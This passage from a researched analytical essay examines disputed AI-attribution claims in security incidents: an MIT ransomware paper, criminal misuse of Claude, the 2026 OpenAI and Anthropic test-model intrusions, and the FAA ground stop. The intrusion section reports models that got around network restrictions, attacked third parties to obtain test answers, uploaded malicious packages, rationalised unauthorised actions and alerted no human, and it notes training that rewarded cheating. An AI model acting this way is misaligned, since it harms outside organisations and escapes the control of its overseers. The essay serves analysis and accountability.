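Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these groups, said that CISA, the American cyber security agency, "never said AI anywhere" in the reports, according to *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper* (2025). If he is right, the citations do not support the label for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three-quarters. The title of the page about Akira described the group as "poised" to use AI in 2025, which is not evidence that its 2024 attacks used AI. Only the title of the Funksec source links a group to AI it was already using, though it includes the word "alleged". Funksec accounted for 2.6% of the attacks in the study.

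The total is also wrong. Siegel and colleagues presented 2,811 as all recorded ransomware events, but a later table in their paper lists ten "AI-associated" groups whose attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The 80.83% is therefore the share of eight groups among ten, and it leaves out every other ransomware gang. The remaining two of the ten, Play and Medusa, carried out 539 attacks, and counting them as AI-associated, as the later table does, would have raised the figure to 100%. The paper also gives 2,811 as the total for 2023 and 2024 together, although its own table shows 5,562 attacks by the ten groups in those two years.

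Better evidence about the eight groups would therefore not have rescued the headline figure, because the calculation never covered ransomware as a whole.

The paper's examples had similar problems. Beaumont objected that it described Emotet, malicious software that had been gone for years, as driven by AI. The paper also called the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". Other claims of AI use rested on behaviour that doesn't require AI. For instance, the paper described LockBit's software as using AI models to start encrypting files on nights, weekends and holidays, when fewer staff are watching, but a person can just as easily choose those times.

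Some of the paper's examples were research artefacts, as PromptLock was. Its account of how attackers already use AI includes BlackMamba and EyeSpy, both proofs of concept from a security company. Siegel and colleagues mention near the end that some of the functions they discuss came from "controlled environments", but a reader of the earlier pages would take the prototypes for criminal tools. ESET had at least labelled PromptLock a probable proof of concept.

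### The company behind half the authors

Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for assessing cyber risk. One of them, Vidit Baxi, co-founded the company. The paper's cover listed their employer, so readers could see that part of the commercial interest.

Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* lists Michael Siegel, the paper's lead author and director of the MIT Sloan cyber security group. The news site Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on the company's board and that the company was funding the collaboration. According to *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper*, the paper did not disclose the advisory roles, and Safe Security used the paper to promote an AI product that it described as developed with MIT.

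Safe Security could use the findings to market its product. Its *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* tells customers that traditional security cannot keep pace with AI-driven threats, then introduces the product with the words "That's where SAFE comes in". Its *What Is Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* presents the working paper's three recommended types of defence, and a sentence that also appears in the paper, as the company's own advice. The paper's sources for those defences include a Safe Security blog post about how the company was transforming risk management.

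None of this proves that anyone manipulated the numbers, and the arithmetic would be just as wrong if nobody involved had a commercial interest. ESET also sells protection against the threats it announces, yet it published the caveat that made PromptLock less frightening. A commercial interest is a reason to ask how the seller knows that AI was involved. ESET could point to the program's code, which anyone with the samples could examine, whereas Siegel and colleagues had mostly citations.

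### A withdrawal without an explanation

The paper drew little public criticism for months. In May 2025 its main claim reappeared at a members' conference for companies held by MIT's cyber security group, CAMS. The group's co-director, Stuart Madnick, told the audience that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven, according to the group's summary of the event, *AI and Cybersecurity* (MIT CAMS, 2025). Baxi spoke there on a panel that Siegel moderated.

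Trade reporters then stated the claim more strongly. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that more than 2,272 attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the figure came from "comprehensive, real-world data". TechRadar inverted the figure in its headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, which added a claim about the remaining fifth that nobody had investigated either.

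After Beaumont criticised the paper, MIT took it down by 3 November, just under seven months after its date. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quoted him calling the findings "almost complete nonsense", and reported that Marcus Hutchins, another well-known security researcher, had laughed at the methodology. A note in the paper's place said that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". The critics could work from the paper's tables and citations, which had been public since the spring. The paper stayed up for so long because few people with the relevant knowledge had checked them.

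Siegel said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. These points are reasonable, but the call to find a way to measure AI use is hard to reconcile with having published a measurement of it to two decimal places.

MIT Sloan also published a news article based on the paper. The revised version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, has a neutral title and an editor's note. The school removed references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews", according to the note, which was still there in May 2026, six months after the withdrawal. The note omits the 80% figure and the reviewers' findings, so someone who had already quoted the figure would not learn from the page that it was unsound.

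MIT's removal of the paper was a limited retraction, because MIT stopped publishing the claim but did not say that it was wrong. The critics showed that the paper gave no adequate evidence that most of these groups used AI, and the paper's own table shows that the percentage came from an incomplete total. The true share might be much lower, but nobody has measured it.

### The number after November

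The 80% figure kept circulating after MIT took the paper down. Expedient's *The AI Paradox* (2025), a blog post by a cloud services company, cited "a staggering 80% of current ransomware attacks" and credited MIT Sloan. The page is dated 6 November, days after the withdrawal, but its web address suggests that Expedient first published it on 28 October. If so, the company repeated the claim in good faith and then failed to update it. Sivesind's article was also still uncorrected in July 2026.

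PromptLock fared better in later accounts such as Splunk's, which call it a proof of concept, though the broad claim that it was the first of its kind persists.

These repetitions were in marketing and trade news. Unlike with Oldsmar, nothing in the coverage of either correction connects the claims to a law, an official warning or testimony. The more likely harm was to budgets, since a company that believed AI was behind most ransomware might spend money on AI-based defences before fixing weaknesses that attackers exploit with or without AI. Siegel and colleagues themselves wrote that many attacks rely on unpatched software, bad configurations and stolen passwords, and their advice to deal with those first did not depend on the 80% figure.

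### Criminals who did use AI

On 27 August 2025, the day after ESET announced PromptLock, the AI company Anthropic published evidence that criminals were using its AI. A group had used Claude Code, its coding tool, to steal data and extort money from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* reported that some demands exceeded $500,000. The group used Claude to help choose which data to steal and how to word the threats. Infosecurity Magazine reported that, in a separate case, a criminal used Claude to develop and distribute several versions of ransomware.

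Anthropic has its own commercial interest in publicizing that it catches criminals. But it runs the service the criminals used and could see their requests, which are direct evidence of AI's role in particular attacks. Siegel and colleagues had no comparable evidence. The cases still differ from PromptLock, the NYU prototype built to run without a human operator, because people directed the thefts and used the model as an assistant.

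Programs closer to PromptLock soon appeared outside the laboratory. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* describes a report in which Google's analysts said they had seen malware in real use that relied on language models, and called it "a new operational phase of AI abuse". In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) is sceptical of the hype and expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, but he wrote in April 2026 that hacking groups were actively using it.

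By the summer of 2026 governments were treating the change as established. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of an American policy institute, reported that the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had issued a joint call to company boards on 22 June. Officials had much better evidence available by then, ten months after PromptLock, so the timing does not suggest that either of the 2025 claims prompted the call.

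ESET had therefore noticed a real development early, and Siegel was right that criminals' use of AI was growing. Documented cases can show that criminals use AI, but not in what percentage of attacks, because companies and analysts publish the cases they happen to catch and find striking. A proper estimate would require checking a representative sample of attacks for evidence of AI. That would be difficult, since a fraudulent email written by a model can look just like one written by a person. AI companies can detect misuse of their own services, as Anthropic did, but they have no records of what criminals do with downloaded models on their own machines.

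## AI models that entered outside systems in 2026 and the dispute over the cause

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody has retracted these reports, and the companies have logs of what the models did. Critics disagree about whether to blame the models or the people who set up and supervised the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each first stressed the failure of their test arrangements and later put more of the blame on the models.

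### How OpenAI's account changed

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. According to the notice, which the programmer Willison quoted on his blog, the language model behind the agent was "still not known".

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said in a statement about a "security incident" that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test they were taking. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse to exploit flaws so that it would measure their full ability. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal, and its main point was that security and safety had to keep pace with capability.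 The statement did not use the word "rogue", but the next day *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed that description to the company.

OpenAI amended the statement on 28 and 29 July. It added that the unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for the public, that the test had not given the models direct internet access, and that the models had also used four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI dated each amendment, which CISA had not done when it reworded its Oldsmar advisory. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach tracked the later edits to the published accounts and argued that they would have been a failure only if the companies had made them without disclosing them.

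OpenAI did not revise its statement of 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which gave an incomplete picture. According to OpenAI's later timeline, the internal alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and in late May an OpenAI team had seen an agent using forbidden internet access. Whoever wrote the statement may not have known what the team saw in May, since OpenAI says that even the leaders handling an earlier alert on 5 July did not understand what the agents were doing.

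On 26 August, 36 days after the first statement, OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report. It now said that the models had been misaligned, meaning that they had not behaved as their developers intended, and admitted that safeguards had been missing and warnings missed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updated in September, acknowledges that the company "initially understood" the intrusion "primarily as a security issue". The reattribution was partial, since OpenAI added a cause without withdrawing any.

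The number of known incidents grew too. In late July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the company's agents had been probing the site since May, and Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported another case that the company had kept quiet. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties by late September. The company still ranked the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe, so its July statement may well have been accurate, but readers of that statement would have underestimated how many organisations the models had affected.

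### Anthropic's second assessment

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each case, a model was doing an exercise built by Irregular, an outside testing company, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

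Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, on the grounds that Claude had apparently mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which the company published about six weeks later, still listed the misconfiguration as a cause but no longer accepted the innocent explanation of the models' conduct. It attributed that conduct to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

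Three incidents received close study, and they differ a good deal:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic reran the episode from various points with edited evidence, and clearer signs of a real internet made little difference to the model's actions. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.
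- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded wrongly that it was a replica. It stopped its attack once it recognised the mistake. In most reruns it carried on, so the good outcome was partly luck.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often.

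People are easiest to blame for the Opus 4.7 case, because none of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack, and hardest to blame for the Mythos 5 case, because better information short of outright proof did not help.

Anthropic's decision to fault its own models deserves some weight, because it could have left the blame with a faulty test environment that another company had built. But the decision also partly served Anthropic's interests, since the company advocates a coordinated slowing of AI development and cites these findings in support.

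The company's first search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* noted that Meta had made a similar admission about its own models. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

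### The argument for human failure

On 18 September, the conservative news site Townhall published *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026), an article about a report that blamed people at OpenAI. The headline said that the report "alleges" human failure, while the article's summary said that it "reveals" human error. Neither identifies the report's author or evidence, so they are a poor basis for choosing between the two causes.

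Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, give evidence that readers can check. They drew mainly on OpenAI's own disclosures for this article and for a longer report published by Princeton University. They count 64 days between OpenAI's first sight of trouble and the end of its response:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff did |
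|---|---|
| 26 May | Saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents, but shut nothing down |
| 27 June | Received a monitoring alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 5–7 July | Found a serious compromise of an internal system, made partial repairs and resumed testing |
| 20 July | Confirmed that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face |
| 23–25 July | Shut down the research models, then stopped training and use |
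| 29 July | Found one last version still running |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these were ordinary failures of safeguards, for which a company can be held liable. "There is no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled," they write. They warn law enforcers that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence for it.

Others had reached similar conclusions in the summer. Newport argued that the models had done what such systems are meant to do in a hacking test, and that the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness". Recorded Future, which published *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, sells security intelligence and so gains when customers see the problem as one of defence and oversight.

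The timeline is strong evidence that people could have prevented the intrusion. It is weaker evidence about the models, because people's failure to prevent an intrusion doesn't make it an accident. Attributing the models' outputs to human decisions doesn't rule out misalignment either. If OpenAI rewarded cheating in training, a misaligned model is itself the result of a human decision, made months before anyone configured the test. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which human decisions to examine.

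### What could separate the two causes

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* conceded that OpenAI had removed guardrails and might have botched its test environment, but argued that anyone who did not see the incident as a misaligned AI going rogue was missing the point.

In its instructions, OpenAI asked its models to exploit software in a test, and Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation. Neither company asked for an attack on an outsider. But "find a way in" is an open-ended request, and a model given it without stated limits is easier to excuse than one that ignores a clear prohibition.

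Configuration records show that Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, whereas OpenAI's was supposed to block direct access and the models got around the restriction. "Misconfiguration" therefore describes Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, where the human failures were mostly inadequate monitoring, reduced safeguards and a poor response to warnings.

Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July, before OpenAI had published any of the models' written reasoning, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The August extracts from the transcripts, which include that reasoning, make the claim hard to maintain. One agent wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly out of scope, then cited the goal of finding a solution. Another called the group's actions "clearly unethical" and refused to join. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping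 models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack. The set-up therefore did not force every agent to take part. Gizmodo reported METR's finding that none of the agents alerted a human. Written reasoning is still imperfect evidence, as Anthropic's first assessment showed.

Reruns are the most informative, because researchers can change one thing at a time. The contribution of a faulty set-up is the quantity that Wang and colleagues called τ, the difference in harm between runs with the fault and runs without it. The contribution of the model needs a second comparison. Let *p(m, s)* be the chance that model *m* harms an outsider in set-up *s*. The model's contribution is

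p(m, s) − p(m₀, s)

where *m₀* is a better-behaved model. If harm requires both a faulty set-up and a badly behaved model, each difference equals the whole of *p(m, s)*. Both sides can then say truthfully that the harm would not have happened without the cause they favour, and the two contributions add up to more than 100%. It makes no sense in that case to ask what percentage of the blame belongs to each.

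In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Changing the model therefore cut the rate by about 50 percentage points, but Anthropic believes that properly disconnecting the internet would have prevented all of the incidents. The 30% figure is uncertain because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

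A case without any misconfiguration supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Its usual cyber safeguards were off, as in the other tests.

OpenAI's reruns mostly support the view that the set-up was the cause. OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. It also said its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim is probably a little generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

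But OpenAI also traced part of the behaviour to training. During a run that helped produce the main model, attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common, and training rewarded them. The test then included problems that the model might never solve. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The test should have let the models give up, though better-trained models would have given up even without that option.

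The evidence supports naming both causes for both companies. For Anthropic, the evidence that the model was at fault is strongest for Mythos 5 and weakest for Opus 4.7. For OpenAI, the missed warnings are at least as well documented as the misalignment.

### Which label led to which remedy

If the cause was human error, the likely remedy is to fix the test procedures by isolating the computers, watching the logs and deciding who can stop a run; if it was a misaligned model, the likely remedy is to change how companies train models and when they release them. A company that accepts only the first explanation may release a misaligned model from a secure laboratory, and one that accepts only the second may put a better model through the same insecure test.

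Legislators first focused on the AI model. Two days after OpenAI's statement, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Its sponsors cited the incident, according to Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). A later piece on Democratic congressman Ted Lieu's website argued for the bill by saying that OpenAI's models "went rogue" (Rep. Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026). Six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. Two days is little time to draft an audit bill, so the incident may have influenced its timing more than its content.

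OpenAI could have stopped its models but did not do so for weeks, and federal officials could not have ordered a halt in May or June because they had not heard about the activity. A kill switch is meant for a different problem, the fear that nobody can stop a model.

| Who | Words used for the cause | Proposal or change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Security incident | Tighter infrastructure controls, repair of software flaws |
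| Rep. Lieu's office, August | Models that "went rogue" | Federal power to halt models |
| OpenAI, August | Misalignment, missing safeguards and missed warnings | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, training in when to stop, largest planned training run on hold |
| Anthropic, September | Misconfiguration, biased reasoning and recklessness | Rules for testing partners, more monitoring, new tests before release, more alignment training |
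| Senator Josh Hawley, September | Models "going rogue" and "reckless" leadership | Senate investigation |

Hawley, a Republican, used both labels. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported his criticism of OpenAI's leaders, while IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, quoted the phrase "going rogue" from his letter asking the company 16 questions. The attorneys general of Alabama and Montana announced investigations into a "data breach", a term that puts OpenAI in the same category as any other company with poor security. Nguyen and colleagues object that the language around the official inquiries often slips into talk of rogue agents, but these two announcements are exceptions.

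Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about rogue AI was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. This is a fair criticism of the kill switch, at least as a response to this incident, but it applies less well to the companies' own changes, which by September covered both test security and training. For example, OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts would help whatever the incident is called, because it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

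### What outside investigators could see

Hugging Face detected an AI agent through its own logs before OpenAI said anything. The logs could show what the agent did on Hugging Face's systems, but only OpenAI had records of the models' reasoning, their training history and its staff's decisions. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, stressed in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the public knew of the event only through voluntary disclosure. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien pointed out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that no federal law required a company to report such an internal incident.

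OpenAI allowed an outside review, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as the company's 37-page report. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the slow shutdown in late July. METR also acknowledged that it had not assessed the safeguards, the extent of the compromise or the quality of OpenAI's investigation.

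The terms of the review therefore affected which cause it could document. The reviewers could quote the agents at length but had little to say about the managers, so a reader would naturally focus mostly on the agents. OpenAI's own report did not fill this gap. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contained almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees.

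Nguyen and colleagues consider it significant that OpenAI later fired three researchers who had raised concerns about its internal processes. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and that raising safety concerns played no part in the decision. The researchers dispute this.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms, under which METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can test its interpretation. Anthropic still controls the models and the training records, and METR has access because Anthropic consented.

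The United States has no AI equivalent of the NTSB, which could examine the Texas Tesla's recorder in its own laboratory. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams. California's attorney general has served a subpoena in the state's investigation of the incident, and a subpoena can compel disclosure of the staff messages and decisions that METR's review left out.

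## The US flight grounding of November 2026 and the suspicion of AI

In November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours because its network was failing. It did not yet know the cause, and many Americans suspected AI. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that their models have broken into other organisations' systems, but AI probably had no part in this failure. By early December the FAA had traced it to work on a router in Arkansas.

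### Friday 13 November

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and communications data became unstable at the centres that guide aircraft between airports. ABC News' *FAA issues rare nationwide ground stop; no indication of 'nefarious attack'* (2026) reported that afternoon that the problem affected all of these centres. According to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026), the FAA later put the number at 17 of 22. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, an order that keeps aircraft from taking off, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m.

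More than 3,500 planes were in the air when the order came. Duffy said that radar and communications never failed completely, according to Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026), a blog post summarising early reports by Reuters and others. The previous nationwide stop, in January 2023, lasted about 90 minutes, and this one was the longest since the attacks of September 2001.

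The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that not all of them resulted directly from the ground stop. *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure caused nationwide ground* (Richardson, 2026) gives a figure of nearly 20,000, which may cover more days.

### Why people suspected AI

Three days before the failure, the FAA had extended an AI planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to all 22 centres. Ryan (2026) explains in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that SMART combines about 200 data streams to spot congestion and recommend schedules. FAA specialists review its recommendations. The agency had first introduced it around Washington, D.C., on 21 September.

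Rep. Don Beyer of Virginia called for SMART's suspension on the day it started (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA At Washington*, 2026). On 9 October, a letter to Duffy and the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, complained that lawmakers had seen no safety evaluation and that some staff had learned of the tool only days ahead, if at all (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The letter gave "extensive recent reporting on AI cybersecurity incidents" as one reason for concern and cited a news story about Anthropic's Mythos model. Reports about models that hacked outsiders during tests had therefore already made lawmakers warier of a scheduling tool, which is a very different kind of system.

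Other large systems failed in the same week. In *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, Edwards listed a global Microsoft 365 outage and problems on Monday 16 November at several of the largest American banks.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin then added to the suspicion. In the first days he said there was "zero evidence" of a cyberattack or a rogue AI system, but that investigators had not ruled out either. On 16 November he told Fox News that he had consulted CISA, his department's cyber security agency. *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark* (Backus, 2026) reported CISA's answer that it saw no evidence of an attack and that the outages appeared to be unrelated. Mullin then repeated a theory from an unnamed person in the technology industry that AI programs able to write and repair code were setting off ripple effects in systems too slow for them,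 and said it "kind of makes sense to me."

This was an anonymous guess about several outages at once, with no log or other record from any of them. The headlines made the idea sound more certain. Edwards' headline attributed it to the whole department, and Tangermann's (2026), *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, presented Mullin's speculation as fact, although the article itself was scathing about it.

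### From an overloaded network to a router in Arkansas

On the evening of the outage, Duffy said that switches and routers "got overloaded with data" and gave inconsistent information, but this did not explain why the network had failed. *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reports that by the next morning he had a provisional cause, a faulty router during routine maintenance. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, had been moving lines from copper to fibre-optic cable. Duffy also said more cautiously that day that the cause was either "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment".

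By 15 November the FAA's early findings pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris had been installing a new router. The FAA said that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had destabilised its ageing equipment, and that the network settled once L3Harris blocked both locations. Kite (2026) reported in *FAA ground stop* that the FAA and L3Harris then tested the routers with help from the manufacturers Juniper and Cisco and from the FBI. The FAA stopped installing new Juniper routers and switched off the function involved on more than 60 others.

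L3Harris gave a fuller explanation on 30 November, saying that two types of router had proved incompatible and that moving one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. A day later, Bedford told a House subcommittee that a faulty fibre line in El Dorado and a forced router installation had together caused the failure, according to Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026) reported Bedford's statement that the contractor had inadvertently triggered the ground stop while trying to solve a network problem.

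It is well established that a flood of router traffic destabilised the network, and the FAA has been consistent about El Dorado since 15 November. The dispute is over who or what was at fault. L3Harris blames a mismatch between products and has asked the router's manufacturer for a software change. Juniper says its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". Bedford points to the line and how the contractor did the work. L3Harris and Juniper both have business to protect, and the FAA has some reason to stress its contractor's mistakes over its own supervision, although Bedford has said he takes full responsibility.

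All three accounts could be partly right, since two products might coexist without trouble until someone forces an installation on a bad line. Installer error also has a precedent. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that a technician from Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris, had misconfigured a router and caused a 2009 FAA outage that delayed 820 flights. However, a single case from 17 years earlier is only weak evidence against the contractor.

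The inquiry was still open when Bedford testified. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), published the same day, cited a person familiar with the inquiry who had told The Washington Post that investigators had made no final determination. On 14 November, Duffy had blamed a "faulty router"; by the time of Bedford's testimony, the explanation was a faulty line and a forced installation. This modest change took 17 days and kept the blame within the same maintenance work.

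### Three different claims about AI

People who blamed AI for the week's outages could have meant that an AI tool had failed, that attackers had used AI, or that organisations had broken their own systems while hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found. The evidence for each claim differs, as would the remedy.

Duffy rejected the first claim on the evening of the outage. "There was no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened today," he said, adding that the tool was not connected to the core systems controllers use to track flights. He did not yet know the cause of the outage, so he based his denial only on how the systems were connected. The tool's vendor, Air Space Intelligence, also denied any link.

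The FAA later ruled SMART out because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This reasoning is not quite complete, since a tool that reads 200 streams of data could in principle strain a network just by drawing on it. The router evidence is more convincing. The network recovered after engineers blocked two sites, as one would expect if the flood came from there. So far, only people who run, sell or oversee SMART have cleared it, so an outside check would be useful. But the only evidence against SMART is that the failure came three days after its expansion.

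The second claim has even less support. The Department of Homeland Security saw no indication of a "nefarious" act on the first day, and neither the FAA nor CISA found signs of an attack afterwards. Mullin's remark that investigators had not ruled out an attack or a rogue AI was accurate, but at that stage they had ruled out very little. The FBI helped test the routers, but that would be a sensible precaution after any failure on this scale, even if no one suspected an attack. Proving an AI-enabled attack would also require evidence that there was an intruder and that the intruder used AI. In the ransomware cases of 2025, AI use was hard to prove even when the intrusion was certain.

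The third claim is the most plausible, and it has official support for one outage. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the US director of national intelligence had attributed an outage at the National Security Agency, the country's electronic intelligence service, to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. AI would then be an indirect cause, because its findings prompted the hurried patching that caused the outage.

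That explanation does not apply to the flights. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, suspected that hurried security updates had played a small part, but offered this as an opinion. Duffy said the routers L3Harris was replacing were about 25 years old and should have been retired in 2006. The company had already finished more than 70% of the planned move from copper to fibre. The upgrade was long overdue, and nothing in the FAA's or L3Harris's accounts suggests that anyone was hurrying to close a security hole.

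Microsoft's outage fits the third claim only loosely. According to Bot Mutiny, Microsoft blamed the outage in its preliminary report on a hidden bug in a July Windows update and a surge in traffic. An update can evidently cause trouble months later, but that does not show that Microsoft rushed out the July update to fix something AI had found.

### Stopping flights without naming a cause

The FAA said it had acted "out of an abundance of caution" after a technical problem. Its standing instructions, *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)*, let it define a ground stop by airport, airspace or equipment, and note that stops usually come with little or no warning. The FAA stopped flights on 13 November because controllers could not trust their data, which would have been true whether the cause was a hacker, an AI tool or a bad cable.

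The grounding order therefore did not become a false alarm when the explanation changed. Copenhagen's airport closure was easier to question later because it depended on there being a drone, as did the official explanation for the El Paso closure. Authorities can act on a symptom alone only if it is dangerous in itself and they can observe it directly. The FAA could see its own network failing, whereas Danish officials had to decide what a witness had seen in the sky.

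Deciding to act on a symptom still leaves the question of how large the response should be. The FAA did not list five of the 22 centres as unstable, and its instructions require staff to explore alternatives to ground stops because the stops are so restrictive. A regional stop might have been enough, but a controller watching the instability spread had good reason to doubt that it would stay regional.

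Ending the disruption also required at least a rough diagnosis. Duffy later criticized L3Harris for taking too long to locate and contain the problem, and the company promised to invest in better monitoring.

Publishing a provisional cause within a day gave reporters something concrete to check but did not stop the AI theory. Mullin aired the theory two days after Duffy blamed the router. Greenwood expects many people to keep believing it whatever investigators find, and blames technology companies for spending years telling the public how powerful and dangerous AI is.

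The quick public statements also harmed L3Harris. Duffy admitted that "we haven't determined what the fault was", yet over the same weekend he accused the company of "incompetence", according to Tangermann. By 17 November, Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee were asking Duffy and Bedford for a clearer account (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Democrats Demand Clear & Fact-Based Answers From DOT, FAA*, 2026). Duffy could have named the site and the equipment, details that have held up, without judging the contractor's competence before the tests were finished.

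No agency adopted the AI explanation. Mullin came closest, but he presented it as someone else's theory after reporting that his own experts saw no evidence of an attack. Congressman Ted Lieu, whose website had carried an argument for an AI kill switch after the Hugging Face intrusion, was among those who objected, writing, "How about we get some facts before just saying stuff?"

### What lawmakers asked for afterwards

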